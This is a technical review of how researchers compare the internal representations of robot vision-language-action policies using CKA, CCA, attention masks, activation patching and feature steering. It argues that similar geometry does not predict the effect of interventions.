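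The comparison used the action expert's activations at the first denoising step because that is the only step where the expert receives the same input at every training stage. Later inputs depend on the velocities each version has already predicted. At the first step, however, the activations are still close to noise. If the noise differs from frame to frame but is the same for both models, it is a shared input and can raise the similarity score. Using one noise sample for all frames avoids this, and repeating the measurement with a few other samples shows how much the score depends on the sample.

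Averaging over all tokens can obscure the instruction's contribution to a similarity score. If a policy has 256 image tokens and 12 instruction tokens, a plain average gives the instruction tokens less than 5% of the weight. Averaging image and text positions separately and reporting two scores is safer.

### A protocol for comparing two policies

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. For example, a CKA of 0.6 does not mean that two policies are 60% alike. Most of the steps below therefore produce something to compare a CKA value with.

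1. Record the episodes once and feed the same frames and instructions to both policies. Demonstrations that neither policy trained on are a good source, with some failed attempts added. Report each task suite separately.
2. Choose the layers, token positions and denoising step before looking at any scores. If the study searches for the best-matching layers, repeat the whole search in every shuffle.
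3. Draw one frame from each episode and compute the numerator of debiased CKA and the two terms under its square roots. Repeat this for many draws, average each of the three quantities, and only then divide. Nguyen and colleagues average over batches of images in this way. The number of episodes is now the sample size, so 200 short episodes are worth far more than 10 long ones.
4. Shuffle whole episodes at least 200 times, pairing frames from the same relative point in their episodes. This keeps any similarity that comes only from both models tracking progress through a task in the baseline. Shuffling across all tasks tests whether the models share anything specific to an episode, including which task it is. Shuffling within each task is stricter, because the models must also agree on differences between episodes of the same task.
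5. Compute the same score for untrained copies of both policies, and for their vision-language models before robot training.
6. Add a second score, such as neighbour overlap between episodes, and calibrate it with the same shuffles. If the two scores disagree, report both.
7. Recompute the score on many random halves of the episodes. The spread of the results is roughly the standard error of the full estimate. The usual bootstrap draws episodes with replacement, which puts exact copies into the matrices and inflates the score again.

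## What CKA and CCA studies of robot policies have found

Most researchers who have computed CKA on robot policies have compared two parts of one network, one layer at two stages of training, or one layer's activations before and after a change to the input. Few have compared two separately trained policies, and the clearest example comes from self-driving cars rather than robot arms. There is therefore little evidence on whether, say, $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA have similar representations of the same camera frames. Two studies each measured the geometry of representations in two policies and also intervened on both, so one can check whether the geometry would have predicted the effects of the interventions.

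### Two parts of one network

*PAIR* (2026) describes a VLA with what it calls Bridge Tokens and compares how the space of these tokens and a second space arrange the same frames. The comparison uses 500 frames, two from each of 25 trajectories in each of ten tasks. Linear CKA within a task averages 0.887 and lies between 0.865 and 0.909 for every task. Shuffling whole trajectories within a task, which keeps each trajectory's two frames together and in order, lowers the score to 0.148.

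A shuffle within tasks is the stricter baseline, so the score of 0.887 reflects more than the task and the progress through it. But a high score is much less surprising between two parts of one model than between two models, because one part may be computed from the other.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared image and text activations in $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the image positions into one vector and those at the text positions into another, then computed linear CKA between the image and text vectors over many pairs of images and sentences. They did this at three stages: the vision-language model before any robot training, the policy after general robot training, and the policy after fine-tuning on LIBERO.

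In $\pi_{0.5}$, the similarity between image and text was spread over the middle layers and changed a lot from stage to stage. In OpenVLA, it was smoother but often weaker in the middle layers, and the high values were mostly near the first or last layers. Shi and colleagues suggest that the attention pattern may explain the difference. Image and text positions can attend to each other in $\pi_{0.5}$, whereas in OpenVLA the image comes first and each position attends only to earlier ones, so the image activations contain nothing about the instruction. The similarity score therefore measures mixing in both directions in $\pi_{0.5}$, but only the flow from image to text in OpenVLA.

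They never computed CKA between $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA, so this is a within-model replication that happens to use CKA.

### One policy at several stages of training

Ruiz and colleagues trained $\pi_0$ on the ten tasks of a LIBERO suite one after another, mixing in stored frames from earlier tasks to keep it from forgetting them. On the original scenes, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points in LIBERO-Spatial and rose slightly in the other three suites. On altered versions of the same scenes, such as those with different lighting, camera angles or starting poses, it fell by an average of 40 points in LIBERO-Spatial, 48 in LIBERO-Object, 42 in LIBERO-Goal and 16 in LIBERO-10.

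The study computed CKA between the checkpoint that had just learned a task and the final checkpoint to find where the network had changed. In the vision encoder, the scores for original and altered scenes differed by at most 0.02. The vision-language part had a small but consistent gap, changing more on altered scenes. The action expert had the largest gap, though it varied widely between tasks in the two harder suites.

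Ruiz and colleagues warn against reading much into the size of these gaps, because a different checkpoint drove the arm in each condition. They recorded the final checkpoint on the original scenes, but it usually failed on the altered scenes, so there they recorded the checkpoint that had just learned the task. The gaps may therefore partly reflect the difference in recordings. Ruiz and colleagues point out that the vision encoder processed the same frames and had almost no gap. This offers some reassurance, but an encoder that processes single images may be insensitive to which checkpoint drove the arm even if an action expert is not. The study also covers only one model with one random seed, and it includes no intervention on the activations.

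A linear probe for gripper position trained on the original scenes did badly on the altered ones, but a probe trained on the altered scenes recovered much of the accuracy. The model's activations still encoded gripper position, but differently enough that the original probe no longer worked well. CKA alone could not have shown this, because the score could also be low if the information had disappeared.

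Shi and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between training stages for $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA. They compared each layer with itself at two stages and averaged the results over layers, separately for the image positions, the text positions and both together. The text activations changed most in $\pi_{0.5}$. In OpenVLA, they kept their geometry better, and training mainly changed the image activations and the average for both together.

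These results are less well supported than the one in *PAIR*. Shi and colleagues acknowledge having no shuffled baseline. They also gave both models a neutral caption, "a photo of a robot" followed by the instruction, rather than the prompt the policies receive when controlling an arm. The four LIBERO suites contain only 40 instructions, so there are at most 40 different texts, regardless of the number of frames.

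If the pattern is right, $\pi_{0.5}$ might depend heavily on its text activations, because robot training changed them so much, and OpenVLA might depend less on its own. Shi and colleagues also tested this with an experiment.

### Hiding the text from the actions

They blocked attention between chosen positions and let the policy control the simulated arm. An attention layer with a mask $M$ computes

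$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}+M\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the usual queries, keys and values and $d$ is their width. Setting $M_{ij}=-\infty$ stops position $i$ from attending to position $j$, and $M_{ij}=0$ changes nothing. The table gives success rates in per cent when the mask applies to every layer, with 200 episodes per suite.

| Model | What the mask blocks | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
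|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Nothing | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Actions to all text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Actions to the instruction only | 86.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Actions to the start and line-break markers only | 57.5 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Actions to images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Images and text to each other | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
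| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Images and text to each other, and actions to all text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA | Nothing | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | Actions to all text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | Actions to images | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

OpenVLA depends on text more than $\pi_{0.5}$ does, the opposite of what the CKA scores had suggested. The text representations in $\pi_{0.5}$ changed most in training, but the model can act without text on three of the four suites. OpenVLA fails completely without text, even though training largely preserved the geometry of its text representations.

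These results are compatible because neither high nor low drift predicts reliance. Drift compares the text activations before and after training, while the mask tests whether the trained policy's actions need to attend to them. Training may change an activation because the policy is learning to use it, or because nothing in the robot data keeps it from changing. A well-preserved activation may be one the policy never uses, or one that was already good enough.

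The masks are also harder to interpret than the success rates suggest, because OpenVLA's text region contains much more than the instruction. Its prompt is a fixed question about what the robot should do, with the instruction in the middle and a short label at each end. Shi and colleagues hid this whole region. As a check, they also tried hiding only a line break, which made almost no difference. They never hid the instruction words alone, so the 0% can't be attributed to the instruction.

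There is good reason to suspect that the rest of the prompt matters. OpenVLA's image activations contain nothing about the instruction, so the first positions that can combine the image with the complete instruction are the instruction's last words and the prompt text after it. Hiding the text region prevents the actions from using any of these positions, which could make a policy fail even on a task it could identify from the image.

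The masks separate these things better in $\pi_{0.5}$, and LIBERO-Goal is the most informative suite because its table looks the same in all ten tasks. A policy without access to the instruction should succeed about 10% of the time, by doing one of the ten tasks regardless of the instruction. When the actions can't attend to the text, $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeds 96.5% of the time, so the instruction must reach the actions by another route. Blocking attention between images and text lowers success to 11.5%, even though the actions can still attend to the instruction directly. The instruction apparently reaches the actions through the image positions, which incorporate it before any action is generated.

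Results from Grant and colleagues fit this account. When they replaced the instruction with an empty string, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal and from 91.0% to 31.6% on LIBERO-Object. Shi and colleagues conclude that the strong route from images to actions limits the role of language in $\pi_{0.5}$. That conclusion is too strong for LIBERO-Goal, because the same route appears to carry the language information.

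In another experiment, Grant and colleagues gave $\pi_{0.5}$ an empty instruction and overwrote its whole vision-language part with activations from a successful run, which raised success on LIBERO-Goal from 6% to 80%. The successful run had the correct instruction, and its image positions had attended to that instruction, so the injected activations could carry the instruction as well as the scene. In a related misreading, Wulff and Cangelosi cite this result as evidence that fine-tuned VLAs are effectively vision-only.

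On LIBERO-10, hiding the instruction from the actions lowers $\pi_{0.5}$'s score by 7.5 points, while hiding only the start and line-break markers, which contain no information about the task, lowers it by 36. The start marker probably matters because it receives a large share of the attention, roughly 28–45% according to Shi and colleagues. Softmax weights add up to 1, so if the marker had 40% of the weight and the mask removes it, every other weight grows by a factor of $1/0.6\approx1.67$, and the layer's output changes in a way that did not occur in training. Most of the drop to 39.0% may therefore have little to do with language.

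Blocking attention between images and text reduces the success rate on LIBERO-10 to 0%, but also hiding the text from the actions raises it to 71.5%. Presumably, text activations formed without access to the image are so unusual that they disrupt the actions, and the second mask prevents this. A 0% success rate under a mask can therefore mean either that the policy needed the information the mask removed or that the mask created harmful activations.

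Shi and colleagues state in their limitations that the masks test only what is necessary under one particular intervention. They also masked short runs of layers to see where the dependence lies. On LIBERO-10, hiding the image from the actions around the most vulnerable layer of $\pi_{0.5}$ reduced success to 4%, while hiding the text at any one place made little difference. OpenVLA had wider vulnerable regions, where several masks reduced success to 0%.

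### Changing the instruction

Wulff and Cangelosi studied $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 by changing the instruction and leaving everything else alone. They drew 10,000 time steps at random from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways:

- a synonym for a verb or noun
- a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- a reversed direction, such as "left" for "right"
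- the name of an object that appears in no LIBERO scene
- an empty string

For each change to the instruction, they computed the CKA between activations under the original and altered instructions at each layer of the action part. They also measured each layer's causal effect by patching in its attention output from the original instruction and recording the change in the squared error of the model's predicted flow-matching velocity.

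In GR00T N1.7, CKA and the causal effects agree for most changes to the instruction. Synonyms alter the geometry least and the empty string most, and the causal effects follow roughly the same order. The CKA curve dips every four layers, which matches how often the model attends to the words of the instruction. The two measures disagree for reversed directions, which produce some of the largest causal effects, particularly in layers 3, 5 and 7, but barely change CKA.

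In $\pi_{0.5}$, CKA stays high throughout, with visible drops only for the empty string and for reversed directions. Reversed directions also have the largest estimated causal effects in this model, so the two measures don't clearly disagree.

Another difference is that verbs matter slightly more than nouns in $\pi_{0.5}$, while nouns matter more in GR00T N1.7. In both models, naming an object that isn't there has surprisingly little effect. In GR00T N1.7, the effect is about the same as that of using a synonym, even though naming an absent object makes the task impossible and using a synonym doesn't change its meaning.

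Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that reversed directions barely change the geometry because words like "left" and "right" occur in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings. The small difference between those embeddings could still have a large effect on the arm. This is a hypothesis, and they didn't measure the distances between the words. Another possibility is that CKA is not sensitive enough to detect the change. The camera images are identical under both instructions, and differences between images may account for most of the variation among frames. CKA also ignores any shift that is the same for every frame.

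Wulff and Cangelosi also tested each change on a different set of frames, because they left out frames whose instructions the change didn't apply to. The empty string applies to every frame. Of the ten LIBERO-10 instructions, only two contain "left" or "right", and another two mention a back compartment or a bottom drawer. The results for reversed directions therefore come from at most about four tasks, probably ones in which direction matters a great deal. Comparing all five changes on the frames from those few tasks could separate the effect of the kind of change from the effect of the kind of task.

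Error is always measured against the original demonstration, so it rises whether the model follows a reversed direction or is merely disrupted by it. The study uses recorded frames, so it doesn't show whether any of these effects would make an arm miss its target.

This also explains how the study can be consistent with the masking results above. Reversed direction words affect the expert of $\pi_{0.5}$, although hiding the text from that expert barely lowers success on most suites. A reversed word can change the image positions and reach the expert through them. The outcomes also differ, since a prediction can move further from the demonstration without making the task fail.

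### A causal measure that fails in one model

Most of the causal effects in this study are estimates. True activation patching needs another forward pass for every layer and position. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore mainly used attribution patching, which needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them together. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the error $\mathcal M$:

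$$\text{effect}(\ell)\approx\big(a_\ell^{\text{clean}}-a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}}\mathcal M .$$

This estimate assumes that the error changes linearly between the two activations, so it can be far off where the error curves. For example, if the activation is a single number $a$ with error $(a-1)^2$, and patching moves $a$ from 0 to 3, the error rises from 1 to 4, a change of +3. But the slope at 0 is −2, so the estimate is $-2\times3=-6$, which has the wrong sign.

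They checked the estimates by running true patching on some of the layers. The table shows how well the two sets of effects correlate.

| Model | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

In GR00T N1.7, attribution patching is an excellent substitute for true patching. In $\pi_{0.5}$ it is close to useless, and it fails worst for reversed directions, where it predicts the largest positive effect of all the changes while true patching gives a negative effect. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the attribution patching estimates are 0.0013 or less, while the true effects are strongly negative.

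Wulff and Cangelosi find that attribution patching underestimates the effects in most layers of $\pi_{0.5}$, which weakens two of the comparisons between the models. They conclude that GR00T N1.7 is more sensitive to language overall because its attribution effects are larger, but part of that difference may come from the method. The finding that geometry and causal effect don't clearly separate in $\pi_{0.5}$ also relies on estimates that true patching contradicts. The evidence that they separate in GR00T N1.7 is stronger.

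Even where the two methods agree, the sizes of the effects are safer to use than their signs. By the formula, a negative effect means that restoring the original activation lowers the error, as expected if the instruction helps. But Wulff and Cangelosi explain negative values in the last layers as cases where the altered instruction brings the model closer to the right answer, which is the opposite of what the formula implies.

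Anyone repeating an experiment in several policies should therefore validate attribution patching in each one. Someone who had checked it only in GR00T N1.7 and then applied it to $\pi_{0.5}$ would have seen no sign of the problem in the output.

### Comparisons between separately trained models

Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, compared a small agent's embeddings of 108 instructions with language models' embeddings of the same sentences. They measured similarity with neighbour overlap and the Procrustes distance rather than CKA or CCA. The agent learned from demonstrations to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in BabyAI, a two-dimensional grid world. It has no pretrained language component, so its representations of the words come entirely from learning to act.

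With 15 neighbours per sentence, the overlap was between 0.66 and 0.70 for the language models Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek and the vision-language model BLIP. It was 0.35 for BERT, 0.31 for the vision-language model CLIP and 0.13 for random vectors. The paper presents this as evidence that language, vision and action lead to partly shared structures of meaning.

But random vectors are too easy a baseline. The 108 instructions are all the combinations of six verb phrases, three objects and six colours, so each sentence has $5+2+5=12$ others that differ from it in only one of these slots. Two models that only counted matching slots would both put those 12 sentences among the nearest 15, for an overlap of at least 0.80. Much of the measured overlap could therefore come from shared words, and a word-counting model would have been a better comparison.

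The two scores also give different results for BLIP. Its neighbour overlap with the agent is close to that of the language models, but its Procrustes distance from the agent is above 0.85, compared with about 0.75 to 0.80 for the language models and about 1 for random vectors. Milano and Nolfi note that neither score measures whether the models could do the same job.

Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems*, address much more directly whether two policies are alike. They trained several versions of a driving policy that takes a front camera image, a navigation command and the car's current state, and outputs a path for the car. One version uses a vision-language model to process the image, and the others use ordinary vision networks. All have the same type of planner, a diffusion transformer, but each has its own weights. The main comparison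 is between the vision-language version and one built on a vision transformer (ViT).

| Measure | After the image model | Just before the output |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.213 | 0.537 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Canonical correlations above 0.8 | 5 of 28 | 28 of 78 |
| Share of the vision-language version's variance in those directions | 29% | 53% |
| Share of the ViT version's variance in those directions | 56% | 77% |

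CKA more than doubles from the first place to the second, while the mean canonical correlation barely changes. As the last three rows show, more directions match closely by the end of the planner, and those directions hold much more of the variance. CKA takes that variance into account but the plain CCA average does not, so a study that reported only the average would have missed the change.

Shuffling the scenes brought CKA close to zero, so sample size doesn't explain the similarity. Ang and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the planner compresses different visual information into a shared space for decisions. A simpler possible explanation is that both planners learned to produce similar paths for the same scenes, so their activations just before the output should be fairly similar whatever happens earlier. Both policies also receive the same navigation command and information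 about the car's state, which could raise the score further.

Ang and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder to separate features the two policies share from those only one has. CKA within the shared features was 0.98 or higher, but it was still about 0.8 when they deliberately paired the wrong scenes, because training rewards the autoencoder for making the two policies' shared features match. They rightly treat this number as a check that training worked, not as evidence of similarity.

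The study also tested whether the activations could be used in practice to choose which policy to trust in a given scene. On the NAVSIM driving benchmark, the vision-language version scores 90.80 out of 100 and the ViT version 88.88. The vision-language version does better by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 in 257 scenes, and the ViT version does better by more than 0.2 in 253. A selector that always picked the better path would score 93.58.

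CKA gives one number for a whole set of scenes, so it can't be used to choose a version for each scene. Ang and colleagues tried selectors that use information about each scene, including CCA-based signals, the shared and separate autoencoder features, and the activations themselves. Four hand-written rules based on the autoencoder scored between 89.92 and 90.29, worse than always using the vision-language version. The best trained selector, a self-attention network with the activations as input, reached 90.96, a gain of 0.16 points out of a possible 2.78.

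A selector that looked at the two planned paths along with the scene reached 91.75 with the same two policies to choose from.

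## Why similar geometry does not guarantee the same intervention effect

CKA and CCA compare only activations, but the effect of an intervention also depends on how later layers turn the altered activation into a movement.

Let $h$ be the activation at some layer for one frame. Let $F$ be everything downstream of it: the remaining layers, the action head and, in a flow-matching policy, the remaining denoising steps. The output is $F(h)$, and a small change $v$ alters it by about

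$$F(h+v)-F(h)\approx J\,v,\qquad J=\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}.$$

For a layer of width 1,024 and an action of seven numbers, $J$ is a 7 × 1,024 matrix. Each column lists how much the seven numbers change when one dimension of the activation rises by one unit. Adding $v$ to the activation in one policy and $v'$ in another has the same effect on the action if $Jv=J'v'$.

The formulas for CKA and CCA contain no $J$. Replacing the trained layers after the compared layer with random ones in both networks would change $J$ but leave every similarity score at that layer the same. A score therefore can't determine an intervention effect by itself. It can only be indirect evidence, to the extent that training gives networks with similar activations similar downstream layers too.

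### Two copies of one signal

The smallest example needs two neurons. Suppose both neurons in a layer carry the same signal $a$, such as the side of the table the object is on, so the activations are $(a,a)$. Three models have these activations on every input, and all three output $a$. They differ only in how the output depends on the two neurons.

| Intervention | Output uses the first copy | Output uses the second copy | Output averages both |
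|---|---|---|---|
| None | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| Erase the first copy | 0 | $a$ | $a/2$ |
| Add 1 to both copies | $a+1$ | $a+1$ | $a+1$ |

CKA and every other similarity score are 1 between any two of these models. Yet erasing the first copy reduces one model's output to zero and doesn't change another's. Comparing the models on more frames would not reveal this difference, because the two copies are identical on every frame. However, pushing both copies together has the same effect in all three models, as the last row shows.

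Robot policies may well contain such spare copies. When Grant and colleagues removed single SAE features, the success rate did not change in 28% of the concept-task combinations tested in SmolVLA, 54% in $\pi_{0.5}$, 59% in GR00T N1.5, 82% in X-VLA and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT. They interpret this as redundancy, but some of the features may never have mattered, and a success rate is too coarse to show small changes in movement.

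OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT have similar activations but respond differently to the same intervention. Grant and colleagues fed both models the same images and compared the average activation at each layer. The cosine similarity was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 and at least 0.98 up to layer 28. But replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions makes OpenVLA fail at almost every layer, while OpenVLA-OFT still succeeds in 80.1% of rollouts on average. The reconstructions were about equally accurate, explaining 87–96% of the variance for OpenVLA and about 93% for OpenVLA-OFT. The main difference between the models is that OpenVLA outputs its actions as tokens and OpenVLA-OFT does not. However, cosine similarity between average activations is weaker evidence of similar geometry than CKA, because a large constant offset shared by all frames also brings it close to 1.

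### Small directions with large effects

In the earlier toy model $(10a,b)$, the object's side $a$ has 100 times the variance of the gripper decision $b$, and it counts 10,000 times as much in CKA. Suppose the downstream layers multiply the second neuron by 10 and leave the first unchanged. Both signals then contribute equally to the output variance, since $10^2\times1=1^2\times100$. The gripper decision now matters as much for the action as the object's side, but it still has almost no influence on the CKA score. Reversing the direction words in GR00T N1.7 may be an example, since it barely changed CKA but had some of the largest causal effects.

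SAE reconstructions are a rough test because they change an activation only slightly. The table shows the share of the variance that the reconstructions miss and what happened when Grant and colleagues substituted them for the real activations during rollouts. All figures are averages over layers.

| Model | Variance missed | Success, original | Success, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, action expert | 0.2% | 67.3% | 67.2% |
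| X-VLA | 0.8% | 95.2% | 50.6% |
| GR00T N1.5, action part | 1.0% | 83.9% | 80.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, action expert | 1.8% | 89.9% | 81.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.2% | 95.4% | 80.1% |

X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 lose about the same share of their activation variance, but success falls by 45 points in one and 4 in the other. So the size of a change in the activations is a poor predictor of its effect. Errors in low-variance directions could explain this result, but so could a few badly reconstructed frames that barely change the average, because one bad frame at the moment of grasping can ruin a rollout.

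In $\pi_{0.5}$, success fell much further, from 89.9% to 3.3%, when the reconstruction gave all 50 action positions the same averaged vector. The reported share of missed variance was at most 5%, but that figure probably refers to the averages on which the autoencoder trained. If so, it excludes the differences between positions that the averaging removed.

### Why a steering strength does not carry over

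Multiplying all of a model's activations by 10 leaves CKA unchanged. If the next layer's weights are a tenth as large, the outputs don't change either, but $J$ shrinks to a tenth of its size. A push that had moved the arm 3 cm would then move it only about 3 mm.

Setting the push as a percentage of the activation's length solves this problem, but it doesn't help when the models scale individual directions differently, a difference CCA also ignores. For the toy models $(a,b)$ and $(10a,b)$, both canonical correlations are 1. In $(10a,b)$, a push worth 20% of the activation's length is enough to flip the gripper decision from −1 to 1. In $(a,b)$, where the activation is much shorter, the same percentage moves it only 14% of the way.

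Steering lowers success much more in some real policies than in others. Grant and colleagues multiplied the activity of chosen SAE features by −3, which lowered success by 84 points in the expert of $\pi_{0.5}$ and by 6 points in OpenVLA-OFT. Multiplying by 9 lowered success by 68 points in GR00T N1.5, and multiplying by 5 lowered it by 3 points in SmolVLA. They suggest that manipulation needs great precision, that errors accumulate over a chunk of 50 actions, and that policies trained on demonstrations don't correct themselves. But SmolVLA also outputs 50 actions at a time and learned from demonstrations, and it was the least affected. More likely explanations are a difference in $J$ and the fact that the edit in SmolVLA reaches only the feed-forward output.

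### Activations that no frame produces

Interventions often create activations that none of the recorded frames produce. To measure how far their cross-task injections went, Grant and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the expert's activations on six LIBERO-Goal tasks and computed the Mahalanobis distance

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

which measures distance from the mean $\mu$ relative to how much the activations normally vary in each direction. At layer 16 of $\pi_{0.5}$, the median was 17.5 for ordinary activations they had held out and 40.7 for activations they injected from the other four tasks. Only 0.4% of the injected activations fell within the range that contains 95% of ordinary ones.

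Part of this gap comes from the choice of tasks. Adding the source tasks to the fit reduced the average distance of injected activations from 46.9 to 32.9 and raised that of ordinary activations from 18.0 to 20.0. With those tasks included, 38.9% of the injected activations at layer 17 were within the ordinary range. A CKA score computed on frames from all ten tasks would therefore cover more of the region that injection reaches than a score computed on frames from six.

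Distance from ordinary activations doesn't by itself predict what the arm will do. The random vectors in the earlier control were at least as far away, yet they didn't produce the other task's movements. The distances mean only that a similarity score based on ordinary frames is a poor guide to how two policies respond to activations this far from ordinary ones.

The approximation $Jv$ also gets worse as the push gets larger. In a further experiment on $\pi_{0.5}$, Grant and colleagues blended the live activation with the one from task A,

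$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{live}}+\alpha\,h_{A},$$

and ran 35 episodes of task B at each value of $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Episodes that resembled A | Successes at B | Mean cosine with B's normal actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34 | 0.904 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 19 | 0.782 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 3 | 0.312 |
| 0.75 | 35 | 5 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 35 | 4 | 0.147 |

The first quarter of the dose lowers the cosine by 0.12. At half the dose, the measured cosine is 0.31, below the 0.66 expected from a linear decline. Two policies could have the same $J$ at ordinary activations and still reach this steep drop at different doses.

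### From one action to a whole rollout

Even if two policies respond to a push with nearly the same first action, their rollouts can end differently, because small differences in position can grow from step to step. As a simple model, let a position error $e_t$ change by a constant factor at each step,

$$e_{t+1}=\rho\,e_t .$$

With $\rho=1.05$, an error of 1 mm grows to 19 mm in 60 steps. With $\rho=0.95$, which describes a policy that steers back towards its target, the error shrinks to 0.05 mm. The factor $\rho$ depends on how the policy reacts when it is slightly off course and on the physics of the task. Activations from recorded frames contain little information about either.

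The blending experiment is consistent with this. At a quarter of the dose, most episodes still didn't resemble task A, yet successes at task B fell from 34 to 19. Small differences in the starting layout can have as large an effect. On one LIBERO-10 task, $\pi_{0.5}$ failed in all 25 episodes from one block of consecutive random seeds but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring blocks. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 23 of the 25 episodes in the block where $\pi_{0.5}$ always failed.

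### Same function, different representation

A network with two linear layers is simple enough for an exact answer to how far behaviour and geometry constrain each other. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study

$$\hat y=W_2W_1x,\qquad h=W_1x,$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation. (This is Erin Grant, not the Grant of the robot study.) Braun and colleagues describe all the weights that reach the lowest possible training error and sort them by what else they minimise. For each class, they ask whether the training data determine the matrix of similarities between inputs, which is also the basis of CKA.

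| Class of solution | What it also minimises | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the whole map $W_2W_1$ | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activations and of $W_2$ | Fixed by the data |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of $W_1$ and $W_2$ | Fixed by the data |

"Nearly arbitrary" is meant literally. For a task of placing items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found an optimal network whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant. In a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, they arranged the hidden activations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. The two classes of network with a fixed matrix generally have different matrices, so a network from one class and a network from the other can have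 a similarity score below 1 even when they compute the same function.

Conversely, changing only $W_2$ changes the function but leaves the representation unchanged. In simulations, Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The accuracy depended mainly on the two networks' classes and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

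Robustness to noise in the weights restores the link between function and representation. Noise in the inputs doesn't, because the extra error it causes is proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$, in which the hidden layer doesn't appear separately. Accuracy on new data doesn't either. With suitably scaled noise in the weights, the expected error is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2P}\big(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\big)$$

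for $P$ training inputs $X$. Only solutions with minimum representation norm make this as small as possible.

The two-copies example shows why this helps. Suppose independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs each copy. Averaging the copies instead of using one reduces the variance passed on from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/2$. Two models selected for robustness would both average, so erasing the first copy would halve the output of both.

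More generally, any two minimum-representation-norm solutions to the same task differ only by a rotation of the hidden layer, and $W_2$ rotates with it, so a push in one network has exactly the same effect as the rotated push in the other. This requires both networks to have learned the same task. If the second learns to output $-y$ instead of $y$, its similarity matrix is identical to the first's, but every rotated push moves the output in the opposite direction.

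It is unclear how close a trained VLA comes to such a solution. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours small norms, but a policy with billions of parameters can still have a lot of redundancy.

### What the usable-information theorem guarantees

The most direct argument for trusting geometry is a proof that representational similarity implies functional similarity. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ functionally similar for a task $Y$ if neither adds any information about $Y$ to what the other already provides. In terms of entropy $H$, the uncertainty that remains about $Y$, this means

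$$H(Y\mid Z_1)=H(Y\mid Z_2)=H(Y\mid Z_1,Z_2).$$

Two representations are representationally similar if neither adds information about the input $X$ beyond what the other provides. Neither can then add information about any quantity computed from $X$, such as which side the object is on. Representational similarity therefore implies functional similarity for every task whose target $Y$ is such a quantity.

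Real decoders have limited power, so the paper also defines the information that a given family of predictors, such as linear ones, can use. This is how much the family's best achievable average loss falls when its predictors have access to the representation. The implication still holds for the restricted family if combining any two of its maps gives another map in the family.

Almudévar and Ortega tested whether one network's layer could stand in for another's, using 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. For each pair, they fitted a map from one layer's representation to the other's and fed the mapped representation into the second network's remaining layers. As the representations approached a perfect match, the chance that this hybrid kept at least 95% of the second network's accuracy approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity also met this threshold, so similar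 geometry was sufficient but not necessary for preserving accuracy. In fully connected networks, linear CKA closely tracked how well a rotation and a rescaling could match the two representations ($R^2=0.937$). Almudévar and Ortega compared only networks of the same type and included no transformers.

The theorem is correct, but it defines function as what someone could decode from a representation. The models with two copies satisfy all its conditions, since their representations are identical and neither adds anything to the other. After someone erases the first copy, a new decoder could still recover $a$ from the second copy in every model, but the model whose output uses only the first copy fails because its output weights are fixed. The experiments use trained downstream layers only on unaltered inputs, so they don't measure how those layers respond to an edit.

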